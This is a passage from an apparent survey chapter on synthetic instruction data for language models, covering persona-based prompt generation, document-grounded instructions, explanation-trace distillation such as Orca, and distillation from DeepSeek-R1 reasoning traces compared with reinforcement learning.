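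It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the personas, because the team did not train Qwen2-7B on 1.07 million problems written without them. A million worked solutions from GPT-4o would probably have helped a small model a lot whatever the source of the problems. The comparison with Qwen2-7B-Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the personas either, because it compares a model specialised in maths with a general assistant.

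The evidence that the problems are varied is also thin. Ge and colleagues took pairs of personas at several levels of similarity, had a model write a problem for each persona, and compared the embeddings of the two problems. The problems were generally less alike than the personas. When the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. They concluded that Persona Hub can keep data diverse even at a billion examples. But they used only about a hundred pairs at each level, and a million problems make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a million were near-copies, there would be half a million of them, and a sample of this size would almost certainly include none.

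### Comparisons at equal size

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) did make this kind of comparison in *PiKa*, for a later dataset built from Persona Hub. They created the dataset by giving GPT-4o one persona at a time, favouring specialists in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, and keeping the more demanding of the resulting prompts. They then trained the Llama 3 8B base model on different sets of 10,000 examples. They compared the resulting models with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, as was done for Magpie, and scored them both with and without the correction for length.

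| Training prompts | Difficulty, out of 10 | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without personas | 3.11 | 13.84% | 15.53% |
| Written with personas, easy | 2.91 | 21.86% | 14.95% |
| Written with personas, medium | 3.64 | 24.36% | 17.84% |
| Written with personas, expert | 7.39 | 31.01% | 30.32% |

The first two rows are close in difficulty, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of personas. With personas, the corrected score rises by 8 points and the raw score falls slightly. The student trained with personas probably wrote shorter answers that the judge rated about as highly, which is a modest improvement.

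Moving from the easy prompts to the expert ones raises the corrected score by another 9 points and doubles the raw score. Yin and colleagues attribute this gain to difficulty. On this view, personas help mainly because a specialist persona draws out a specialist question, and less because they add variety. PiKa's prompts are less varied than those of Magpie, the dataset of prompts drawn from an almost empty input, as measured by how close prompts are in meaning to their nearest neighbours. But the table has no row for expert-level prompts written without personas. GPT-4o might have produced equally hard questions if the prompt had asked for them.

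The cleanest comparison comes from a much narrower task, turning a typed query into search filters such as make, price and mileage. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) worked with the car marketplace Autotrader UK on a small model that does this. They had six large models write queries for given sets of filters, using nine versions of the prompt. The plain version only asked for a faithful query. Others added a personality (high, low or neutral on each of five traits), a list of demographic facts about a UK postcode, a style of syntax, or adjectives such as "reliable". The sets of filters and the number of training examples were the same for all nine versions.

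The test set was 1,214 queries written by people. The score was F1, which combines the share of predicted filters that are correct with the share of correct filters that the model finds. The plain prompt gave 75.98 out of 100. Every other version did better, from 76.91 for syntax alone to 79.62 for personality, adjectives and syntax together. The demographic facts gave 79.19. Four pairs of prompts differed only in whether they included a personality, and including one raised the score by 1.1 to 2.1 points in every pair.

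High scores went with similarity to the test queries, not with variety of wording. The syntax instructions varied the wording most but helped least on their own, while personality hardly changed the variety of wording and helped more. Most of the test queries came from volunteers who had read a description of a buyer's situation and tended to write in the first person. The personality and demographic prompts also pushed the models towards the first person, so part of the gain may come from matching the test's style. However, personality also helped in three of the four pairs on queries that people had written freely.

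Real customers' queries on the site averaged 4.8 words, and many were just a make and model, while the synthetic ones averaged 17.6. Some synthetic queries also did not match the filters. Ventirozos and colleagues had three models, from the same families as three of the query writers, examine the 927 synthetic queries that every trained model got wrong. The three judged 37% of these unfaithful by majority vote, usually because the query left out a constraint. Of the nine prompts, the personality prompt had the lowest share of unfaithful queries among its failures, at 28%, and the prompts with syntax instructions had the highest, at 38 to 42%. So a persona does not have to make the data less accurate, but pushing hard for varied phrasing may.

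### Personas in a full training recipe

Persona Hub soon became part of larger training recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, with all the data public. The team used about 250,000 personas to write prompts for skills that public datasets covered poorly, producing 219,940 maths problems, 34,999 Python exercises and 29,980 instructions with precise constraints. Together these make up 30% of the 939,344 prompts in the fine-tuning data.

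For the constrained instructions, the team began with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. They wrote one or two examples of each by hand, 33 in all. GPT-4o wrote each new instruction from a persona and one of these examples. For maths and code, it received only the persona and the request, without an example. GPT-4o also solved the maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

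The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without any of the persona data:

| Test | Full data | Without persona data |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 13.5 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.6 |

Lambert and colleagues write that performance fell on all the skills the persona data targeted, including GSM8K, but their table shows GSM8K rising slightly. Nearly all of the overall difference comes from IFEval. The average of the other 11 tests is 58.9 with the persona data and 59.0 without it. The 25 types of constraint also come from IFEval, so the 19-point difference mostly measures the value of practising the kind of instruction that is in the test. Removing 219,940 maths problems may have made so little difference because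 more than 100,000 from other sources stayed in the data.

The team removed these examples without replacing them, so the experiment can't show whether the same number of constrained instructions written without personas would have done as well.

### Wording and content

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested the claim that personas add variety. It compared instructions from Persona Hub and Tülu 3 with two sets written by people, Dolly and No Robots, on five measures. The first is compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because a compression program saves space on repeated strings. The second is the same ratio for parts of speech, which picks up repeated sentence patterns. The other three are the variety of short phrases, how often long phrases recur in different texts,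 and how similar the texts are according to a language model. Higher is better for phrase variety, and lower is better for the rest.

| Prompts | Compression | Compression of parts of speech | Phrase variety | Recurring phrases | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (people) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
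| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both persona datasets are less varied than both human ones on all five measures. Tülu 3 is the least varied on four of them, which is unsurprising given that its instructions grew out of 33 examples and 25 types of constraint. Personas did not make the model-written prompts as varied as the human ones, but they may still have had an effect, which the table cannot rule out because it includes no prompts that a model wrote without personas.

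A further experiment includes that condition, though for answers instead of prompts. Two large models answered 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with a detailed persona from Persona Hub, and with a coarse version that kept only the first clause. For instance, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Personas made DeepSeek-V3's answers somewhat more varied, lowering their compression ratio from 2.36 to 2.27 with detailed personas and 2.30 with coarse ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, both kinds lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.71, but long phrases recurred more often than without personas. Simply telling Llama to keep its answers about as short as the human ones lowered the ratio further, to 2.57.

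The extra detail in Persona Hub's descriptions therefore added little, at least to the wording. In sampled answers about the best day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek-V3 suggested Napa Valley and Muir Woods with or without a persona. As the PR manager, it merely presented them as good material for influencers. Llama's voice changed with the persona, but it recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, in all three conditions.

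Kambhatla and colleagues note that they measured mostly wording and checked content only through embeddings. Variety in wording and variety in content can move in opposite directions. *DALDALL* (2026) used three to ten personas to rewrite queries in a legal dataset, and found that more personas made the wording more repetitive but the meanings more varied. In creative writing, the persona also affects only how the model answers a fixed prompt, whereas in Persona Hub it determines what the prompt is about, as with the driver and the chemist. The creative writing results may therefore understate the effect of personas in Persona Hub.

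### Personas drawn from census data

The people a model invents don't form a representative population. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models and varied how much of each persona the model wrote. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census statistics. For the second type, a model filled in facts such as income and occupation from fixed categories. The third type added open-ended fields such as political views and hobbies, and for the fourth, the model wrote a free description. The researchers then had models answer questions as these people would.

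The more of a persona the model had written, the further its answers moved to the left. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real result, while with the freely written ones, every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. On other questions, personas with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap one and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The descriptions also became more positive.

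Li and colleagues studied simulated surveys, not training data. If personas are mostly cheerful and progressive, that may do no harm when they are used to generate maths problems. It matters more when they stand in for users who want advice or hold opinions, because the prompts will then over-represent what cheerful, progressive people would ask.

In Nemotron-Personas, a set of persona collections from the chip company NVIDIA, a statistical model chooses the basic facts about each person instead of a language model. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeMo Data Designer* that this model, built from census tables and name records, draws attributes such as age, education and place together because they depend on one another. If a program drew age and marital status separately, it would produce far too many widowed teenagers. A separate step adds personality traits. A language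 model then turns these facts into a profile, and a second call to a model writes personas for particular contexts.

The US collection has a million records and covers more than 560 occupations. When NVIDIA had a language model generate the people without this help, it could not reproduce even the distribution of ages, let alone how education varies by sex and region. By August 2026 there were collections for ten regions. They do not remove every source of bias, because a model still writes the descriptive parts, which caused the drift in the election study. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that filtering the finished data can also upset the balance, because it tends to remove rare and difficult cases.

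These personas are already widely used. NVIDIA used them in several parts of the training of its Nemotron 3 models. The Allen Institute, which had used Persona Hub for Tülu 3, used the US collection to generate about 220,000 verified instructions for each fine-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 reasoning models. The Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese collection to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and fine-tuning on them raised its model's accuracy on legal questions from 15.3% to 79.3%. But the baseline was the model before training, and 138,000 examples on the right subject might have produced much of the gain with any personas or none. NVIDIA's report does not compare a student trained on data from census-based personas with one trained on data from invented personas.

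*Persona Generators* (2026) tries to cover the whole range of traits and opinions, including combinations that few people have, rather than match a population. This may be a better goal for training data, since a student needs some examples of unusual requests even if real users rarely make them. The method has a language model repeatedly rewrite the code that generates the personas, and keeps the versions that produce more varied ones. The resulting personas also matched real distributions of human traits better than those from methods designed to copy the statistics.

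### Instructions grounded in documents

Persona Hub reduces a web page to a sentence or two about someone who might read it. The facts on the page are lost, so the model has to write the task from what it learned in training. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the page, and its dataset, SynthQuestions, contains a million instructions, each based on a document, an imagined user and a reason for asking.

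They selected 29,000 demanding instructions written by real users from 1.92 million conversations in seven public datasets. For each instruction, a program found a related web page, and Llama 3 70B described who might have asked and why. These served as examples for the reverse process, in which a model takes a new document, generates a user with a motive, and writes what that user would ask. For a medical abstract about detecting several mutations at once in thyroid cell samples, the model described a researcher who wants to build a better diagnostic tool and has read about the limits of current tests. The resulting instruction was to design a tool that tests for the mutations together and deals with the high rate of missed cancers. A bare persona such as "a medical researcher" would probably not lead to such a specific instruction.

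Instruction backtranslation, described in the previous section, also pairs web pages with instructions, but it uses the page as the answer. In SynthQuestions, the page provides only the background and a model writes the answer, so the page does not have to be a good answer itself. The student therefore learns from the model's account of the facts, which Zhu and colleagues did not check for errors.

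Llama 3 8B trained on the million examples had a length-corrected win rate of 18.87% on AlpacaEval 2. It beat the same base model trained on three other open synthetic datasets, two of them ten times as large, but scored below the best model trained on Magpie data and Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The more informative test held the size at 100,000 examples and removed the grounding, so Llama 3 70B was given real instructions as examples and wrote new ones without a document, user or motive.

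| Training data, 100,000 examples | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| SynthQuestions without maths and code documents | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| No grounding, examples similar to each other | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No grounding, examples chosen at random | 10.64 | 43.77 |

Grounding raised the AlpacaEval score by about 5 points, and including maths and code documents made little difference. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, grounding raised the score by 13 to 15 points, but about 8 of those points came from the maths and code documents. More than half of the improvement therefore came from choosing documents on the right subject, which a developer could also do with a list of topics.

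This is better evidence than Persona Hub offers, because the sets are the same size. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the persona, since Zhu and colleagues removed the document, the user and the motive together. A run with documents but no imagined users would show whether the users add anything beyond what the documents provide.

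## Explanations as training data: Orca and its precursors

Self-Instruct and persona prompting mostly generate prompts, which the teacher answers in its usual way. Other methods change the answers by having the teacher explain how to reach each one. These explanation traces are usually only a few sentences long.

### One question, two responses

Suppose the question is "Tickets cost £8 each, and a group of five gets £6 off the total. How much does the group pay?" The teacher could respond in either of these ways:

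| Response | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|
| 34 | 1 |
| Five tickets cost 5 × 8 = 40 pounds. The discount is 6 pounds, so the group pays 40 − 6 = 34 pounds. The answer is 34. | 32 |

The counts treat every word, number and symbol as one token, which is roughly what a real tokenizer does.

The bare "34" doesn't show how to reach it. In the explained response, as in the earlier example about a train, the student can use intermediate results: when it first has to predict "34", it has just read "40 − 6 =". For a question $x$, an explanation $r$ and an answer $a$, the loss on the whole response is

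$$-\log p(r, a \mid x) = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

The last term is small once the explanation is given, so the student mostly learns to write the explanation. But when the student later answers a question, a mistake in its explanation usually makes the answer wrong too.

Bare answers can still teach a student a lot about one task. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. Training on answers alone raised its MuSiQue score from 34.2% to 56.2%. However, its score on similar questions from another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and its score on QuALITY, a reading test, fell from 62.3% to 52.3%. When the student trained on its own correct responses with their explanations, it reached only 42.6% on MuSiQue, but its scores on the other two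 did not fall. Training on bare answers seems to have taught the student more about MuSiQue than about combining facts in general.

### Small models trained on a large model's steps

By 2022, researchers knew that large models solved more problems with chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its steps before answering. Small models mostly wrote illogical steps and gained nothing from it. In December 2022, three groups reported fine-tuning small models on steps that a large model had written. All three discarded explanations that ended in a wrong answer.

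In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) used the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as the teacher and an 11-billion-parameter T5 as the student. PaLM produced usable explanations for 5,337 of 6,725 training problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset. The student solved 8.1% of the test problems when trained on answers alone and 22.0% when trained on the explanations, while the teacher solved 56.9%. When a program corrected the student's arithmetic, its score rose from 22.0% to 38.2%, so it often had the right steps but miscalculated.

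Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) ran a wider test, on 12 tasks, in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They gave the teacher, InstructGPT-002, no worked examples, only the phrase "Let's think step by step" after each question. The table shows results for six of the tasks, with a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the student. For the results in the last column, the teacher wrote up to 64 explanations per question in the two arithmetic sets and up to eight per question in the others.

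| Task | Teacher | Student, bare answers | Student, one explanation | Student, several explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 78.9 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 64.7 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| Date Understanding | 73.9 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| Coin Flip | 92.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 76.2 | 56.8 | not tested |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no facts) | 53.6 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

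Training on one explanation per question beat training on bare answers on seven of the 12 tasks. Training on several explanations per question helped a great deal, and on Date Understanding it let the student outperform its teacher.

On CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which depend more on general knowledge than on reasoning, training on bare answers worked clearly better than training on explanations. The comparison also favoured bare answers, because they were the dataset's correct answers and covered every question, while the explanations covered only questions the teacher got right. On StrategyQA the teacher did barely better than guessing, so many of the explanations that were kept probably reached the right answer by luck.

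In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022) found the same split between maths and facts. They used GPT-3 to teach a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. GPT-3's explanations raised the student's GSM8K score from 4.6% to 12.9% but lowered its StrategyQA score from 61.1% to 55.9%. Facts written by people raised the StrategyQA score slightly, to 62.8%, and Shridhar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's facts were often wrong. Magister and colleagues report a gain on StrategyQA, from 68.1% to 72.0%, but in their table the 72.0% is for the explanations supplied with the dataset, and the score for PaLM's explanations is only 67.2%.

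Shridhar and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two students, one that broke a problem into smaller questions and one that answered them in turn. The pair scored 17.9% on GSM8K, compared with 14.1% for a single student trained on human-written steps. All of these scores are very low by current standards, but the experiments showed that a small model could learn to reason in steps, at least within a narrow task.

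### The explanation as a second target

A student that explains before it answers has more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five steps of a five-step explanation right only 59% of the time. It also writes far more text for every answer.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, avoided both problems by making the explanation a separate task. They put a label in front of each question, and the student learned to give only the answer after one label and only the explanation after another. The total loss is

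$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Once training is over, users ask only for the answer, so the explanations add no cost. The teacher was again PaLM, and the student in the following comparison was a T5 with 220 million parameters. The first two datasets ask whether one statement follows from another.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
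|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Explanation and answer in one sequence | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Explanation and answer as two tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training the student to write the explanation and answer in one sequence helped little, and on two datasets the student did slightly worse than when trained on answers alone. Making them separate tasks improved results on all four datasets, though by less than three points except on ANLI. It also took less data. On e-SNLI, a student trained this way on only an eighth of the examples beat one trained on all the answers. A larger T5, with 770 million parameters, outperformed PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the data. But T5 had trained on thousands of examples of this one task, while PaLM was given only a few in its prompt, so the result doesn't make T5 the better model in general.

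Learning to explain can help a student even if it never explains anything in use. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested why by moving the explanation to after the answer. They trained three small models on each of three sets of multiple-choice questions, and putting the explanation after the answer worked best in all nine combinations. On CommonsenseQA, for example, GPT-2 scored 63.1% with no explanations, 67.2% with explanations before the answer and 70.9% with explanations after it.

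They then shuffled the words of each explanation. GPT-2's score fell to 34.6% when the jumbled text came before the answer, but was still 69.6% when it came after. A few key words from each explanation worked as well as the whole text. So for these questions, the explanations mainly taught the student which ideas connect a question to its answer. This probably doesn't apply to problems like the one about tickets, where the student needs the 40 before it can get to 34.

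For problems of that kind, a developer can keep the explanation first and give the answer more weight. The final "34" in the ticket example is one token in 32, so it makes up about 3% of the average loss. Li and colleagues add a second loss that covers only the answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)L_{\text{full}} + \alpha L_{\text{answer}}$$

With their usual setting of $\alpha = 0.15$, the weight of the final "34" would rise to about 18%.

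### Orca's system messages

Most of these students were trained on one task at a time. In 2023, Mukherjee and colleagues used explanations to train Orca, a general assistant. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), the aim was to teach the student the teacher's reasoning and not just its style.

Orca's prompts came from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks with instructions. The researchers added a system message to each prompt, which is text that comes before the user's request and tells the model how to respond. The survey quotes two examples, "You must generate a detailed and long answer" and "explain like I'm five, think step-by-step". With the second message, the ticket question would produce something like the longer response above, probably in simpler words.

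Each training example has a system message, an instruction, and an answer with an explanation. The system message stays in the prompt during training, unlike the principles in Self-Align, so the student can learn which kind of explanation goes with which message.

The student was LLaMA, and its teachers were ChatGPT and the stronger GPT-4. With two teachers, a developer can train the student first on the weaker one's explanations, which should be easier to imitate, and then on the stronger one's. There is little reason to stop at the weaker teacher. When Ho and colleagues used four versions of GPT-3 to teach the same kind of student, the better teachers generally produced better students. Hsieh and colleagues found that a 20-billion-parameter teacher helped less than PaLM on all four of their datasets. Neither experiment trained one student on a weaker teacher and then a stronger one, so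 they don't show whether the order matters.

Orca 2, from later in 2023, addressed the fact that a small model may need to solve a problem differently from a large one. Its developers trained the student to choose a strategy for each task, using Orca's performance as a guide to what worked. Results from Ho and colleagues show why this could help, since their student did better with reasoning steps on date problems but with direct answers on CommonsenseQA. To learn to choose, the student needs some training prompts that don't specify a strategy. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* credits Orca 2's method with a significant improvement on instructions that need reasoning, but gives no figures.

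Both versions of Orca relied heavily on existing prompts. *AgentInstruct* (2024), a successor, starts from raw documents or source code and uses a group of AI agents to write both the prompts and the responses. Many training recipes now use the much longer reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead of short explanations.

### Explanations written after the answer

An explanation trace may not describe how the teacher got its answer. In some of these datasets it clearly doesn't, because the researchers gave the teacher the correct answer before asking for the explanation. Magister and colleagues did this because it produced more usable data. PaLM's explanations reached the right answer for 60.0% of GSM8K problems without this help and 79.4% with it. In the cases the team examined, PaLM had mostly repaired a missing or incorrect step rather than copying the answer onto the end of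 the same faulty explanation.

Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on them either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed models' written reasoning and checked whether their final answers changed. In 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs, at most 20% of answers changed. These models' answers were usually fixed before they wrote any reasoning, at least on the tasks tested, which included spotting anachronisms.

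Whether an explanation reflects how the teacher reached its answer seems to matter little for the student's accuracy, because the loss depends only on the text. Wadhwa and colleagues also gave their teacher the correct answer before it wrote an explanation, and their students still improved.

Two experiments from October 2026 support this with newer models. Li and colleagues had another model edit the student's own attempts. When an attempt had the wrong answer, they also gave the editor the right one. A frozen copy of the student was then given each version, and the researchers favoured versions that led it to the correct answer. After training, the student scored 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, higher on both than with answer-only training. The editor had been given the answer for only some of the explanations, so the gain isn't all due to those.

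*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compares two students trained on the same answers but different reasoning. The answers came from 5,000 coding examples generated by Anthropic's Fable 5. One student was trained on Fable 5's own reasoning, and the other on new reasoning written to fit those answers by a model from the students' own family, Qwen. The second student scored higher on two coding tests, with 68.3% versus 64.6% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% versus 52.4% on MBPP+.

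The first of these leads is only six problems out of 164, and Wang trained each student once. The first student's HumanEval+ score also fell to 33.5% at one point in training before it recovered, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance. The experiment does show that invented reasoning can work about as well as real reasoning, but it can also fail badly. With answers from another teacher, GPT-6.1-Sol, Wang's method gave scores of 59.2% and 60.1%, while an existing method for reconstructing reasoning gave 3.7% and 6.6%. Wang describes the existing method's text as generic and says it often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

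Errors in the explanations do lower students' scores. Ho and colleagues read the teacher's explanations for Date Understanding and found faulty reasoning in 28% of those with a correct answer. With the same number of examples, students trained only on sound explanations scored 5 to 8 points higher. But removing the faulty explanations without replacing them lowered scores by 5 to 11 points, because it left students with fewer examples.

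### Better answers, worse explanations

Accurate answers are not enough for people who also read a student's explanations. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on explanations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for questions from US medical exams. When they took the most common answer from 64 responses to each test question, training raised accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%. They also had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check one response to each question step by step. The share of steps with errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the teacher's rate was only 17.3%.

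The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the increase appeared with every judge tested. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the trained student's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

Accuracy could rise anyway partly because the original model had often ranked the correct option second, so a small shift was enough to make it first. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a weak measure of whether the facts in an explanation are right. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having an expert's knowledge. The increase was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter student, from 22.8% to 30.6%, and the effect did not appear in their tests on maths and general science. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker to begin with, made fewer errors after training.

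If someone used the student's responses to train another model, keeping only explanations with correct answers, as all three groups did in 2022, would not remove this problem. On questions that Qwen3-8B got right both before and after training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

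## Long reasoning traces from reasoning models

The explanations used to train Orca and the small models before it are a few sentences long and mostly go straight to the answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that shows users all of its working. Its reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. An earlier model, QwQ-32B-Preview, also showed its working, but DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had trained on such traces. These did so well on maths tests that many other groups began building datasets of long traces.

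### False starts and corrections

The company's report on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes some of the training examples. One problem is to find the $n$ for which the smallest possible value of a sum of $n$ square roots is a whole number. The trace first compares the sum to a path across a grid, then uses calculus to get $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. It continues with "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps" and a review of the steps, which shows that the formula is correct. The trace then finds $n = 12$ and checks that the formula gives 145 for that value. A short solution without the detours follows the trace.

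The student trains on all of this with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so it learns to write mistakes as well as correct steps. But a correction usually follows a mistake, so the student also learns what to write after making one. If the student in the earlier five-step example noticed and repaired half of its errors, each step would end up right 95% of the time instead of 90%, and all five would be right 77% of the time instead of 59%.

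The teacher developed these habits during reinforcement learning, and nobody wrote them into its first training data. DeepSeek started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared final maths answers with known ones and ran the model's code against tests. The score depended on the answer and the layout, not on the reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from a US school competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning.

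The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of these traces in a conversational first-person style and had a language model rewrite others to match. It then fine-tuned on several thousand of the rewritten traces before starting reinforcement learning again. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid style mostly reflects this engineering and does not show human-like intelligence. A student model that learns to write "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" is therefore partly copying a style that people chose.

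### 800,000 samples and plain fine-tuning

To make the training data, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning, and kept only those with correct answers. Where no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

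| Domain | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. The average sample has 5,355 tokens, whereas the average output in Self-Instruct had 19 words. DeepSeek estimates that creating the data took 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost $10,000 at its assumed rental price, compared with $202,000 for training R1-Zero.

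DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on these samples, making two or three passes through the data. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. In the table, MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
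|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Current models score far higher, but these results were striking at the time. A student with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on both maths tests. But it scored well below GPT-4o on science and code, so *DeepSeek-R1* overstates the result when it describes the student as better than the best closed models. The 32B student came close to its teacher on AIME. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, but the intermediate model that seems to have written the data scored 74.0%, only 1.4 points above the student.

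### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning produced these habits in the teacher, a developer could also use it directly on the small model. DeepSeek tried this with the base model Qwen2.5-32B, training it for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on the teacher's traces.

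The French company Mistral made the same comparison a few months later with its 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3, and got a very different result. The teacher was Magistral Medium, a larger model that Mistral had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The following table compares the results from *Magistral* (2025) with DeepSeek's on the four tests both companies used.

| Test | DeepSeek 32B, traces | DeepSeek 32B, RL | Mistral 24B, traces | Mistral 24B, RL | Mistral 24B, traces then RL |
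|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 62.1 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |
| Average | 71.6 | 58.5 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 72.7 |

Training on traces beat reinforcement learning by 13 points at DeepSeek, but the two methods were about level at Mistral. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, cite Mistral's results as evidence for distillation, with averages of 60.71 for traces and 58.91 for reinforcement learning. Those averages cover all nine figures that Mistral reports, but two are majority-vote scores, for which the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts. Without those two, the averages are 54.2 for traces and 53.8 for reinforcement learning.

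Most of the difference between the companies' results comes from the reinforcement learning. On AIME, Mistral's model trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.8 points higher than DeepSeek's, despite being smaller, while Mistral's student trained on traces scored 7.2 points lower than DeepSeek's. The teachers account for little of the difference because their AIME scores were close, at 73.6% for Magistral Medium and 74.0% for DeepSeek's intermediate model.

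Mistral's choice of problems probably helped. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Mistral therefore had a model try each problem 16 times and removed the problems it always failed or nearly always solved. It then repeated the process with a stronger model, because filtering with the first model alone would have removed many hard but solvable problems. These and other checks cut 699,000 maths problems to 38,000. Mistral also changed the algorithm so that the model would explore more, for example by letting the probability of rare tokens rise faster. The starting models differed too, and neither company tested how much each of these factors contributed.

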